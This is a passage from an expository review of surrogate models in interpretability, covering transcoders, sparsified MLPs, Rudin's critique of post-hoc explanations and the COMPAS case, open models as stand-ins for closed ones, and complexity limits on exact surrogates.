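A replacement can be more faithful if it replaces less. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when developers train an ordinary language model to reason at length before answering. At each layer of the reasoning model, they replaced the MLP with the corresponding MLP from the base model (the model before reasoning training) and a small transcoder, called an adapter, running alongside it. The adapter only has to reproduce the difference between the two MLPs.

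They measured how often several models disagreed with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model about the top next token, over five million tokens of the reasoning model's own text:

| Model | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| Same, plus adapters with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Same, plus adapters with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
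| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs, retrained to match | 8.5% |

The first two rows are controls. The base model alone agreed with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens, so most of the adapters' 91% agreement would exist without them. The last row shows the result of ordinary retraining, which doesn't require that few units be active. The best adapters came within a point of that result, which suggests that most of their remaining error came from using training data from a different reasoning model.

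The replacement also stayed coherent over long answers, which averaged about 4,000 tokens on one mathematics benchmark and 13,000 on a harder one. Because it agreed with the original on 91% of tokens, its answers would soon have diverged from the original's. But they were about as long as the original's, and with a pair of 32-billion-parameter models they were nearly as accurate.

Hu and colleagues trained all the adapters together, so each one learned from inputs that earlier adapters had altered. To check for accumulating errors, they used adapters in only some layers and the original MLPs in the rest. The output was always closer to the original model's than when they used adapters in every layer. If later adapters had merely been cancelling the errors of earlier ones, some of these mixtures should have matched the original model less closely.

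Adapters gain this fidelity by explaining less, because the base model's MLPs are still inside the replacement, as hard to read as before.

### An image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, tested a full replacement on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. Each of its first 16 blocks has one MLP layer for the image and one for the text prompt. The researchers replaced all 32 of these layers with transcoders, without error terms, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged.

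Across 512 prompts, the internal representations from which the two models produce their final images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. At 0.78, a rescaled copy of one list accounts for about 61% (0.78 squared) of the other's squared size. The replacement kept the composition, object placement and style, but changed textures, small objects and sharp edges.

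The transcoders' squared error was 4% to 30% of the variance in the layer's output for image layers and about 1% or less for text layers. A typical error in the image layers was therefore 20% to 55% as large as the output's usual variation. It is hard to judge whether an image similarity of 0.78 is high without a control, such as the similarity between two images the original model generates for the same prompt.

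When error terms were added at one step at a time, the similarity rose to between 0.985 and 1.000. The remaining difference came only from rounding errors, and it was largest for the first step because later steps amplified those errors. These scores are much higher than the uncorrected 0.78, but part of the gap arises because the uncorrected test used transcoders at all four steps.

### Transcoders and the original neurons

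A simpler alternative to a transcoder keeps the original MLP neurons but sets all except the few dozen most active to zero at each token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests both methods on Google's Gemma 3 and other models with public weights.

On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reduced neurons on their own had a squared error larger than the variance of the layer's output, giving a negative R-squared. The researchers then trained a linear function to adjust the neurons' combined output. This brought the network's predictions closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was still much higher than the transcoders'. The same pattern appeared in other models.

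Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the network's behaviour. That is probably right, but some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear formula partly to reduce KL divergence, the measure used in the comparison, whereas standard transcoders are trained only on reconstruction.

They also compared how the substitutes and the original layer respond to small changes in their input, using the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's was only about 0.3, so even after rescaling, the transcoder accounts for about 9% of the layer's response to small changes in random directions. In later layers, the reduced neurons did as well or better without any training.

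Features that closely copied a single original neuron ("neuron features") scored about as high on their own as the whole transcoder, which scored 0.3. The other features together scored about 0.05. In later layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 58% to 83% of all feature activity.

One likely reason for such a low score is that training penalizes errors in a transcoder's outputs but not in its slopes. On text, a transcoder's inputs also vary mostly along certain directions, so training does little to constrain the slopes in the others. The Jacobian comparison weights every direction equally, so it may exaggerate how badly a transcoder responds to changes that occur in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger interventions.

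Transcoders represented specific things better than neurons did. For each common two-word phrase, the researchers found the best matching feature and checked which text activated it most. That text was the right phrase in 76% of cases with transcoders and almost none with neurons. A transcoder can therefore be easier to interpret than the original neurons while being a worse guide to how the layer responds.

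### Larger changes

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the local replacement model and to the original 18-layer network, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The match got steadily worse over further layers, with more severe errors in the size of the effects than in their direction. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction errors, but their responses to these changes were, if anything, slightly less faithful.

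Circuits still predicted some effects. When the researchers switched off features one at a time in 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the circuit had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This supports using circuits to find which features matter, but the predictions were much worse for features many layers apart.

A replacement model can correctly predict how the original will behave. Hu and colleagues found about 5,600 adapter features, 2.5% of the total, linked to hesitation words such as "wait". Removing them from the replacement more than halved the length of its answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

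In Mazur and colleagues' circuits, the text of the prompt supplied 90% of the influence on image features in the first of the four steps but only 5% in the last. They therefore predicted that suppressing text features for "cat" would remove the cat from an image only if done early. Suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of 36 images, but it never worked in the last two.

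### Matching a layer and performing the task

Another October study, *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (Yu, Wang and Chen, 2026), tested whether a substitute that matches a layer's output more closely also performs better on the task. They replaced two consecutive blocks of Qwen3-1.7B, including attention, with a linear formula. They trained one version to reproduce the blocks' output and another, for the same number of steps, to help the whole network predict the next token. They ran the comparison three times at each of three places in the network, using Wikipedia articles.

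On new Wikipedia text, the version trained on prediction had the lower loss in all nine comparisons. Its average advantage was 0.19 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability about 21% higher. But it was further from the original network, as measured by both the blocks' output and the KL divergence between the final predictions. At two of the three places, it predicted the text better than the original network did, which is a bad sign in a surrogate, as in Zhou's argument about accuracy.

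The order reversed on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in passages from novels. The version trained to match the blocks did better in all nine comparisons. The other version gave correct tokens probabilities 7% to 18% lower on average, depending on the place, and did worse than deleting the two blocks.

A similar reversal occurred in GPT-2. Yu and colleagues had predicted that training on the task would beat a direct fit to the blocks' output on both Wikipedia and LAMBADA. At all five places they tried, training on the task did better on Wikipedia but worse on LAMBADA.

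A close local match was therefore a poor guide to performance on familiar text, but a better guide on unfamiliar text. This may be because training on prediction let the formula adapt to Wikipedia, especially as the Qwen versions trained on only 21 articles. Matching the blocks did not solve the problem of unfamiliar text, since every substitute in Qwen did worse than the original on LAMBADA. These substitutes also differ from transcoders, which have far more capacity and replace only the MLP layers.

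### Choosing a measure

The measures conflict because they answer different questions:

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the substitute reproduce this layer's output? | Reconstruction error | Whether the parts it gets wrong affect the answer |
| Does the replacement give the same next token? | Agreement or KL divergence, without error terms | Differences that build up over a long answer |
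| Can the replacement do the same job? | Task score | Whether it makes the same mistakes as the original |
| Would a change have the same effect on both? | The same intervention on replacement and original | Changes that nobody has tried |

The last question matters most to someone who wants to know what a network would do if its input or internals were different, and good scores on the first three don't answer it. The choice of inputs matters for all four. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text could have large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

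## Can a surrogate give the same answers for different reasons?

Suppose a bank's network approves every applicant with a permanent job and nobody else, while a surrogate approves every homeowner and nobody else. In the bank's records, 98% of applicants have both a permanent job and a home of their own, or neither. The surrogate therefore agrees with the network 98% of the time, although the two models share no features.

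A tester can expose the difference by changing the records and running both models again:

| Change to every record | Network (uses z) | Surrogate (uses w) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original answer | Original answer | 98% |
| Flip z, leave w alone | Reverses | Stays the same | 2% |
| Flip w, leave z alone | Stays the same | Reverses | 2% |
| Flip both | Reverses | Reverses | 98% |
| Set z by tossing a coin | Random | Stays the same | 50% |

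When only z changes, agreement falls from 98% to 2% because every match becomes a mismatch and vice versa. A refused applicant who relied on the surrogate would save up for a house, which would not change the network's decision.

Nobody could have detected this from the original score. A second surrogate that uses z, but makes random mistakes on 2% of records, would also score 98%, and it would still score 98% after z was flipped. The records do contain a clue, since the network follows the job whenever job and home differ, but they differ in only 2% of records, and a tester has to know which two features to compare. If z and w were equal in every record, both surrogates could have perfect fidelity, and collecting more records of the same kind would never distinguish them. An intervention can distinguish them because the tester changes z without changing w.

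Nearly all the altered records have a combination of features that is rare in the originals. A bank that only wants to forecast next month's approvals may not care how well the surrogate performs on them, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which features the network uses or what would happen if one changed.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) raised this problem in a well-known case against surrogates, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation produced by a second model "must be wrong" somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with a network 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which ones.

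Her more important objection is that a surrogate may use completely different features from the original model, even when its fidelity is almost perfect. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicts they will be arrested because they are black, which is false because the model does not use race.

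Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in 2016, describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression used race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, type of charge and whether the person went on to reoffend to predict whether a defendant's score was low or higher. ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score when the other factors were equal.

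The published coefficients show where the 45% comes from. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher score. For a black man who was otherwise the same, it gives 26%.

According to Rudin, ProPublica built a linear explanation of COMPAS that depended on race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

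Her evidence comes from an attempt to reconstruct the score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found the lowest score at each age. The company's documentation describes a linear formula, so these scores should have fallen on a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell on a curve. The argument assumes that at most ages somebody had the lowest possible risk on every other factor, which the researchers could only partly check.

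They then subtracted the curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Across four prediction methods and two COMPAS scores, the models without race were almost as accurate as those with it, since adding race reduced the error by only 1.5% to 3%.

That undermines the inference from ProPublica's regression to the workings of COMPAS, but it doesn't establish that COMPAS doesn't depend on race. A model without race may predict well because other features stand in for it, just as homeownership stood in for a job. Rudin and colleagues also lacked the questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use, and acknowledge that they can't verify their hypotheses. Changing one of a defendant's answers and recalculating the score would be a direct test, but the formula is secret.

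The regression ProPublica published puts defendants into three age groups, rather than assuming that age has a linear effect, as Rudin and colleagues claim. This is still crude, because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. In Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction, the part of the general score that depends on age falls by about 0.74 between those ages, more than the typical error of their predictions. Age and race are correlated in these records, so a crude adjustment for age could make some of the effect of age look like an effect of race.

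### Replies to Rudin

One reply is that a surrogate need only describe how outputs relate to inputs. ProPublica took roughly this position when the company behind COMPAS criticized the regression. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the regression was meant to look for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. Such a relationship can exist even if race is not an input, and a gap between groups may matter to defendants whatever causes it. ProPublica's original article had told readers that the questionnaire did not ask about race.

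Rudin similarly suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. The homeowner surrogate would be a good summary, because nearly everyone the bank approves owns a home. It would be misleading only if someone used it to give advice or to check which features the network relies on. Readers may use it for these purposes anyway. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, found that people trusted a biased model more when a high-fidelity explanation of it left out the sensitive features.

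Philosophers have gone further, defending surrogates as a source of real understanding. Critics object that a surrogate merely rationalises the outputs of a system that works differently. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a strong version of this objection, that any match between the explanation and the system's reasoning is due to chance, but argues that such explanations are still valuable. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin's "must be wrong" by pointing out that science has never required strict truth. Scientists use deliberate distortions called idealisations, and Sullivan aims to separate these from explanations that deceive.

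The comparison with science only partly supports the use of surrogates. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the calculation leaves out and roughly when the omission matters, as it does for a feather but not for a falling stone. The user of the homeowner surrogate doesn't know that it has swapped one feature for another. The surrogate could still serve as an idealisation for forecasting approvals, but somebody would first have to discover the swap.

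*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) agrees that such checks are needed. It observes that human experts also give unreliable accounts of their judgements, and that the sciences have found ways to manage this without giving up on expertise. It therefore recommends refining and validating explanations, whereas Rudin would replace the models being explained.

Rudin would instead use an interpretable model from the start, which needs no surrogate. This is persuasive for COMPAS, because a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences is about as accurate as COMPAS itself. She proposed banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She had not encountered a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model, though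 she accepted that some might exist.

Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUROC of 0.917 and an additive model trained on the same outcomes had 0.900, so the additive model put about a fifth more pairs of cases in the wrong order (10.0% against 8.3%). The study also turned explanations of the opaque model into predictors, which were only slightly less accurate than the model. This supports the explanations as summaries of the model, but does not show whether they use the same features.

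Rudin's claim that accuracy and interpretability rarely conflict applies mainly to tabular data with meaningful features, such as age and income. A short list of rules cannot answer questions about arbitrary text the way a language model can. An auditor may have to examine a system that somebody else chose, as ProPublica did. In both cases a surrogate may be the only practical option, which makes it more important to test whether it reaches its answers the same way as the original model.

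### A ladder of fidelity

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) developed such tests for language models. Companies keep the internals of many widely used models secret, so outside researchers study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that the findings also apply to the closed ones. The open model serves as a surrogate for the closed one, although nobody trained it to be a copy.

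The tests use questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "true" and "false". For a prompt x, a model's log-odds are

$$\ell(x) = \ln P(\text{true} \mid x) - \ln P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

A positive value means the model favours "true". Some companies show customers the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, so customers can calculate the log-odds without access to the weights.

The attribution of a sentence is the change in the log-odds when the tester removes it:

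$$\Delta\ell_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

For example, a model might give "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.1, for log-odds of ln 8, or about 2.1. If removing a sentence changes both probabilities to 0.4, the log-odds fall to zero, so the sentence's attribution is 2.1. A negative attribution means the sentence pushed the model towards "false".

Chlenski and colleagues compare a surrogate S with an original network T at four levels. In the formulas, h is the vector in a model's last layer just before it computes probabilities, v is the direction in which h must move to favour "true" over "false", and α is the attention a sentence receives:

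| Level | What the test compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds of the two models | r²(ℓ<sub>S</sub>, ℓ<sub>T</sub>) |
| Attribution | Effects of removing the same sentence | r²(Δℓ<sub>S</sub>, Δℓ<sub>T</sub>) |
| Mechanistic: size | How far the removal moves h | r²(‖Δh<sub>S</sub>‖, ‖Δh<sub>T</sub>‖) |
| Mechanistic: direction | How closely that movement lines up with v | r²(cos(Δh<sub>S</sub>, v<sub>S</sub>), cos(Δh<sub>T</sub>, v<sub>T</sub>)) |
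| Mechanistic: attention | Attention to each sentence | r²(α<sub>S</sub>, α<sub>T</sub>) |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention and original's attributions | r²(α<sub>S</sub>, Δℓ<sub>T</sub>) |

Here r² is the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. It is less strict than the R-squared used earlier, because a surrogate whose log-odds were always half the original's would still score 1.

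The first two levels need only the models' output probabilities. The mechanistic tests need the internals of both models, and the cross-level test needs only the surrogate's. The cross-level test matters most to a researcher who has examined a surrogate's internals and wants to know whether the findings apply to a closed model.

The levels are connected, because the log-odds equal h · v. The attribution of a sentence is therefore

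$$\Delta\ell = \Delta h \cdot v = \lVert\Delta h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta h, v)$$

Removing a sentence can move h a long way without affecting the answer if the movement is perpendicular to v. The same removal can therefore move h equally far in two models but shift one towards "true" and the other towards "false".

### Removing sentences

Chlenski and colleagues tested eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four from the Llama family, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give customers any probabilities. The main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, and went as follows:

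1. Give a model the instructions, a passage and a question, and record its log-odds.
2. Remove one sentence and record the log-odds again.
3. Put the sentence back and repeat for every other sentence, including the instructions and the question.
4. Do this for all 3,270 prompts, which contain 27,516 removable pieces of text.
5. Calculate r² for each of the 55 possible pairs of models.

The median r² was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions, and it was higher for predictions in every pair. The most similar models were two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, with an r² of 0.96 for predictions and 0.83 for attributions. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.17.

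Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. The closed models gave slightly different results when the researchers repeated the test, but even the noisiest pair could have reached an r² of 0.91. Two models can also score above zero without responding to the content of a sentence. For example, removing the question tends to move any model away from its original answer. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the two models had given the same combination of answers. The r² after shuffling was 0.18. For sentences in the passage alone, it was 0.40 before shuffling and 0.02 after, so the models do share some of their reasons.

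The attention patterns of the five models whose internals the researchers could inspect were much more alike, with a median r² of 0.90. But one model's attention barely predicted another model's attributions, with a median of 0.002. Chlenski and colleagues call this an "access-validity inversion" because attention requires access to a model's internals but is less informative about causes than a test that anyone can run without that access.

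Part of that failure was inevitable, because attributions can be negative and attention weights can't, so attention can't show which answer a sentence supports. Attention was somewhat better at predicting the size of an attribution regardless of sign, with an r² of 0.20, or 0.14 for sentences in the passage. Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, so two models could attend to the same sentence and extract different information from it.

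The other mechanistic tests fit this account. The models agreed closely on how far a removal moved h (0.84), but much less on how the movement lined up with v (0.20). The first figure is inflated because removing an instruction moves h a long way in every model, and for passage sentences it was 0.60. Transcoders have a similar weakness in how they respond to small changes in their input.

The researchers also rewrote the general instructions for ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, in ten ways and recorded how each version shifted the models' log-odds. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction r² of 0.84 under the new instructions, the highest for any family. But the r² for the shifts was only about 0.1, so the new wording affected even these two closely related models in largely different ways.

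### With the correct answer held fixed

Pooling true and false questions raises the figure for agreement about answers (0.72). The gap between it and the figure for agreement about reasons (0.45) is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models agree much more about answers than about reasons.

Suppose two models give log-odds of about +3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false". Each model's log-odds vary around those values with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other's. With equal numbers of true and false questions, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, so r² is 0.81. But the correlation is zero among the true questions alone and among the false questions alone. The overall correlation is high only because both models usually give the correct answer, which they can do without either having copied the other.

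Attributions largely avoid this, because subtracting one log-odds from another cancels whatever the two have in common. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Questions included | Median r², predictions | Median r², attributions | Pairs in which predictions score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 52 of 55 |
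| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 | 19 of 55 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 | 3 of 55 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2 of 55 |

The gap narrows when the correct answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are also right. In the last two rows, the researchers selected only questions on which the models give the same answer. The comparison of answers therefore reflects only how confident each model is, and the models' confidence levels have little in common. The reversal doesn't mean that models agree more about reasons than about answers.

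The attribution scores hardly change when only the correct answer is fixed, so the evidence that models often differ in their reasons still holds. Prediction scores are still useful for choosing a surrogate, because the rankings by predictions and by attributions had a correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs.

### When an open model is a good guide

Averages over thousands of prompts can hide cases where a surrogate does well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such cases with Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. They checked whether the same sentence in each passage had the most influence on both models. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. This ranking requires no information about GPT-4o.

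In the top third of prompts, the same sentence was most influential for both models 82% of the time. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. In the other two-thirds of prompts, the models agreed only 47% of the time. Results were similar for five other closed or remotely hosted models, and with a small Llama model as the surrogate.

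Qwen's confidence did not help identify these prompts. Across the six models, the typical match was 57% on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the rest. A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for instance when two sentences in the passage make the same point and removing either one changes nothing.

The method also worked much better for "true" answers than for "false" ones. A passage usually states a true fact in one place, but a "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, so there is no sentence to remove.

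Qwen was less helpful for explaining another model's mistake when it didn't make the same one. In the top third of prompts, when both models gave the same wrong answer, their most influential sentences matched 66% to 80% of the time. When Qwen was right and the other model was wrong, they matched 40% to 49% of the time, no better than on the prompts outside the top third. An auditor investigating why a closed model made a mistake would therefore learn little from an open model that didn't make it.

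## Can any simpler model match a network everywhere?

Most of the surrogates described so far disagree with their networks on some inputs. Better data or longer training might remove some of these disagreements, but others are unavoidable for a surrogate of a given size or form. The minimum size of a surrogate that matches a network on every input depends on the function the network computes, not on the number of weights in the network.

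### The shortest program

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$K(g) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p, x) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

Here p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a fixed computer that can run any program. Switching to another computer or programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two. No general method can calculate K(g), but the length of any program that computes g is an upper limit on it.

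Rao's central theorem is that a surrogate g with lower complexity than the network's function f must differ from f on at least one input. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (Rao's version requires g to be simpler by more than a small constant.)

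The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs the network and its surrogate disagree on, so a much simpler surrogate might differ from the network on only one input in a billion. Rao adds a lower bound on the worst error over all inputs, but for a classifier this only means that the two disagree on at least one input, which the theorem already establishes.

A simpler surrogate can even have zero average error. Suppose a network follows a simple rule on every input that occurs and behaves irregularly on the rest. A surrogate that uses only the simple rule has a shorter program than the network's function, yet it matches the network on every input that occurs. Rao's lemma would rule this out, but it holds for average error only if every input has some chance of occurring.

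Rao concludes from the theorem that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. That is right for sufficiently complex networks if "negligible" means no errors on any input, but it doesn't follow if regulators would accept a low average error.

### Functions with no short approximation

For some functions, every short description is wrong about many inputs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a function outputs 0 or 1 for each of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible settings of n binary features. Any one program has a chance of at most e<sup>−2ⁿ/8</sup> of matching this function on three-quarters of the inputs. There are fewer than 2<sup>k+1</sup> programs of up to k bits, so the chance that any of them does so is at most

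$$2^{k+1}\,e^{-2^n/8}$$

This is tiny when k is well below 0.18 × 2<sup>n</sup>. With 20 features, there are about a million inputs, and a program would need roughly 189,000 bits to have a realistic chance of matching three-quarters of them.

Rao states this result for programs of almost 2<sup>n</sup> bits, which is too strong. A program of little more than 0.6 × 2<sup>n</sup> bits could list the function's outputs for 60% of the inputs and answer 0 for the rest, and it would be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs.

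A network that predicts well on new data has learned regularities, so its function as a whole is not random, though Rao suggests that complex systems may behave almost randomly in some regions. For smooth functions, Rao calculates the size of a table that would be good enough. Suppose there are d features between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The table divides each feature's range into m intervals and stores one output for each of the m<sup>d</sup> cells. Its error is at most δ when

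$$m \ge \frac{L\sqrt{d}}{2\delta}$$

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two features need 8 intervals each, or 64 cells in total, and ten features need 16 intervals each, or about a trillion cells. If realistic inputs occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space, the exponent is roughly that lower dimension instead of the number of features.

The table is sufficient but often unnecessary. Rao also states a minimum error for short descriptions of every function this smooth. But a function that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly smooth and has a very short exact description, so the minimum can apply only to the hardest functions.

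### A large network with a short description

A network's weights describe its function, but a far shorter description may exist. For example, modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by some number P, as when 9 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 2 o'clock. A network with one layer of 512 hidden units uses about 174,000 weights to do this for P = 113. If it has learned the task perfectly, the expression "(a + b) mod 113" matches its top answer on every input. Anyone with the network can check this by running all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

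This is consistent with Rao's theorem, because the short program is no simpler than the function the network computes. But the program reproduces only the network's top answers. The network's probabilities are a different function, whose shortest description may be much longer.

The expression also doesn't explain how the network arrives at its answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the usual finding, which is that trained networks place the numbers around a circle and turn addition into rotation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives an idealised version in which each hidden unit has a frequency w and two random offsets, φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub>. Its weights for the inputs a and b and for a possible answer c are

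$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi wa}{P}+\phi_1\right),\qquad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi wb}{P}+\phi_2\right),\qquad \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi wc}{P}+\phi_1+\phi_2\right)$$

The unit adds the first two, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by the third. Averaged over the random offsets, its contribution to answer c is

$$\frac{4}{3\pi^2}\cos\frac{2\pi w(c-a-b)}{P}$$

This average contribution is largest when c is the correct answer. In a finite network the offsets don't average out exactly, but the chance of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. With P = 113 and a single frequency, the runner-up's average contribution is only 0.15% below the correct answer's, so a narrow network could easily confuse them. Using several frequencies helps, because a wrong answer that comes close at one frequency usually does worse at others.

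The proof covers the idealised network, and trained networks only resemble it. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), each unit's weights were concentrated around one frequency. Other internal designs also work. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or both almost surely become perfect as they grow wider. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could lead a network to learn a different mechanism. A network's answers can therefore have an exact description that is very short and easy to check, even though the known descriptions of its mechanism are still approximate.

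### Parity and the form of the surrogate

A function can have a short program and still be out of reach for a particular kind of surrogate. The parity of d bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with one layer of d hidden units can compute it exactly. If s is the number of bits that are 1, and [z]<sub>+</sub> means z with negative values replaced by zero, then

$$\text{parity} = [s]_+ - 2[s-1]_+ + 2[s-2]_+ - \dots \pm 2[s-d+1]_+$$

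With three bits equal to 1, for example, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1.

A decision tree that tests one bit at a time matches the network poorly. If a leaf is reached after fewer than d tests, flipping an untested bit reverses the parity but leads to the same leaf and the same answer, so the leaf is wrong on exactly half of the possible inputs that reach it. If all inputs are equally likely, any tree with depth below d therefore agrees with the network exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. A perfect tree must test every bit on every path, which takes 2<sup>d</sup> leaves.

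With 20 bits, that is 1,048,576 leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves can agree with the network on at most 50.05% of inputs, even if some of those leaves are at full depth. Ordinary tree-building algorithms also have no basis for choosing which bit to test first, because both answers remain equally common after testing any single bit.

Other readable forms handle parity easily:

| Exact surrogate for the parity of 20 bits | Size |
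|---|---|
| Tree that tests one bit at a time | 1,048,576 leaves |
| Decision diagram | 39 tests |
| Tree that tests how many bits are 1 | 21 leaves |

A decision diagram is a tree whose branches can merge. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that diagrams can represent patterns like parity compactly. For parity, branches can merge whenever their counts of 1s so far are both odd or both even, so two tests per level are enough. The tree in the last row uses m-of-n tests like TREPAN's, such as "at least 7 of the 20 bits are 1".

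The size of the tree needed also depends on which inputs it has to match. If only five of the 20 bits vary in practice, a tree with 32 leaves is enough to match the network on every input that occurs.

### Exact trees for piecewise-linear networks

A tree with more complicated tests and leaves can match a very large class of networks exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any given set of units that are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula. Functions made of such linear pieces are called piecewise linear.

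For example, suppose a network has two features and computes [x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>]<sub>+</sub> + [x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1]<sub>+</sub>. An equivalent tree has two tests and four leaves:

| Is x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> positive? | Is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 positive? | Formula at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 |
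| Yes | No | x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> |
| Yes | Yes | 2x<sub>1</sub> − 1 |

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network, meaning one whose layers run in sequence, has an exactly equivalent decision tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for building the tree, which has one level for each hidden unit. The tests for units in later layers depend on the path taken through the tree, because which earlier units are on determines how the original features reach the later ones.

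A tree for n hidden units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> leaves, which is 32 for five units and about 10<sup>30</sup> for 100. But many combinations of on and off units may be impossible. A single layer of 100 units can divide a space with two features into at most 5,051 regions. With 20 features, the limit is about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The parity network has 20 units, but since they all depend on the same count, only 21 of the million or so combinations occur, one for each leaf of the tree that tests how many bits are 1.

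*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a network with M units can encode a tree with 2<sup>M</sup> leaves. The network is much smaller because its branches share weights, whereas a tree represents each branch separately.

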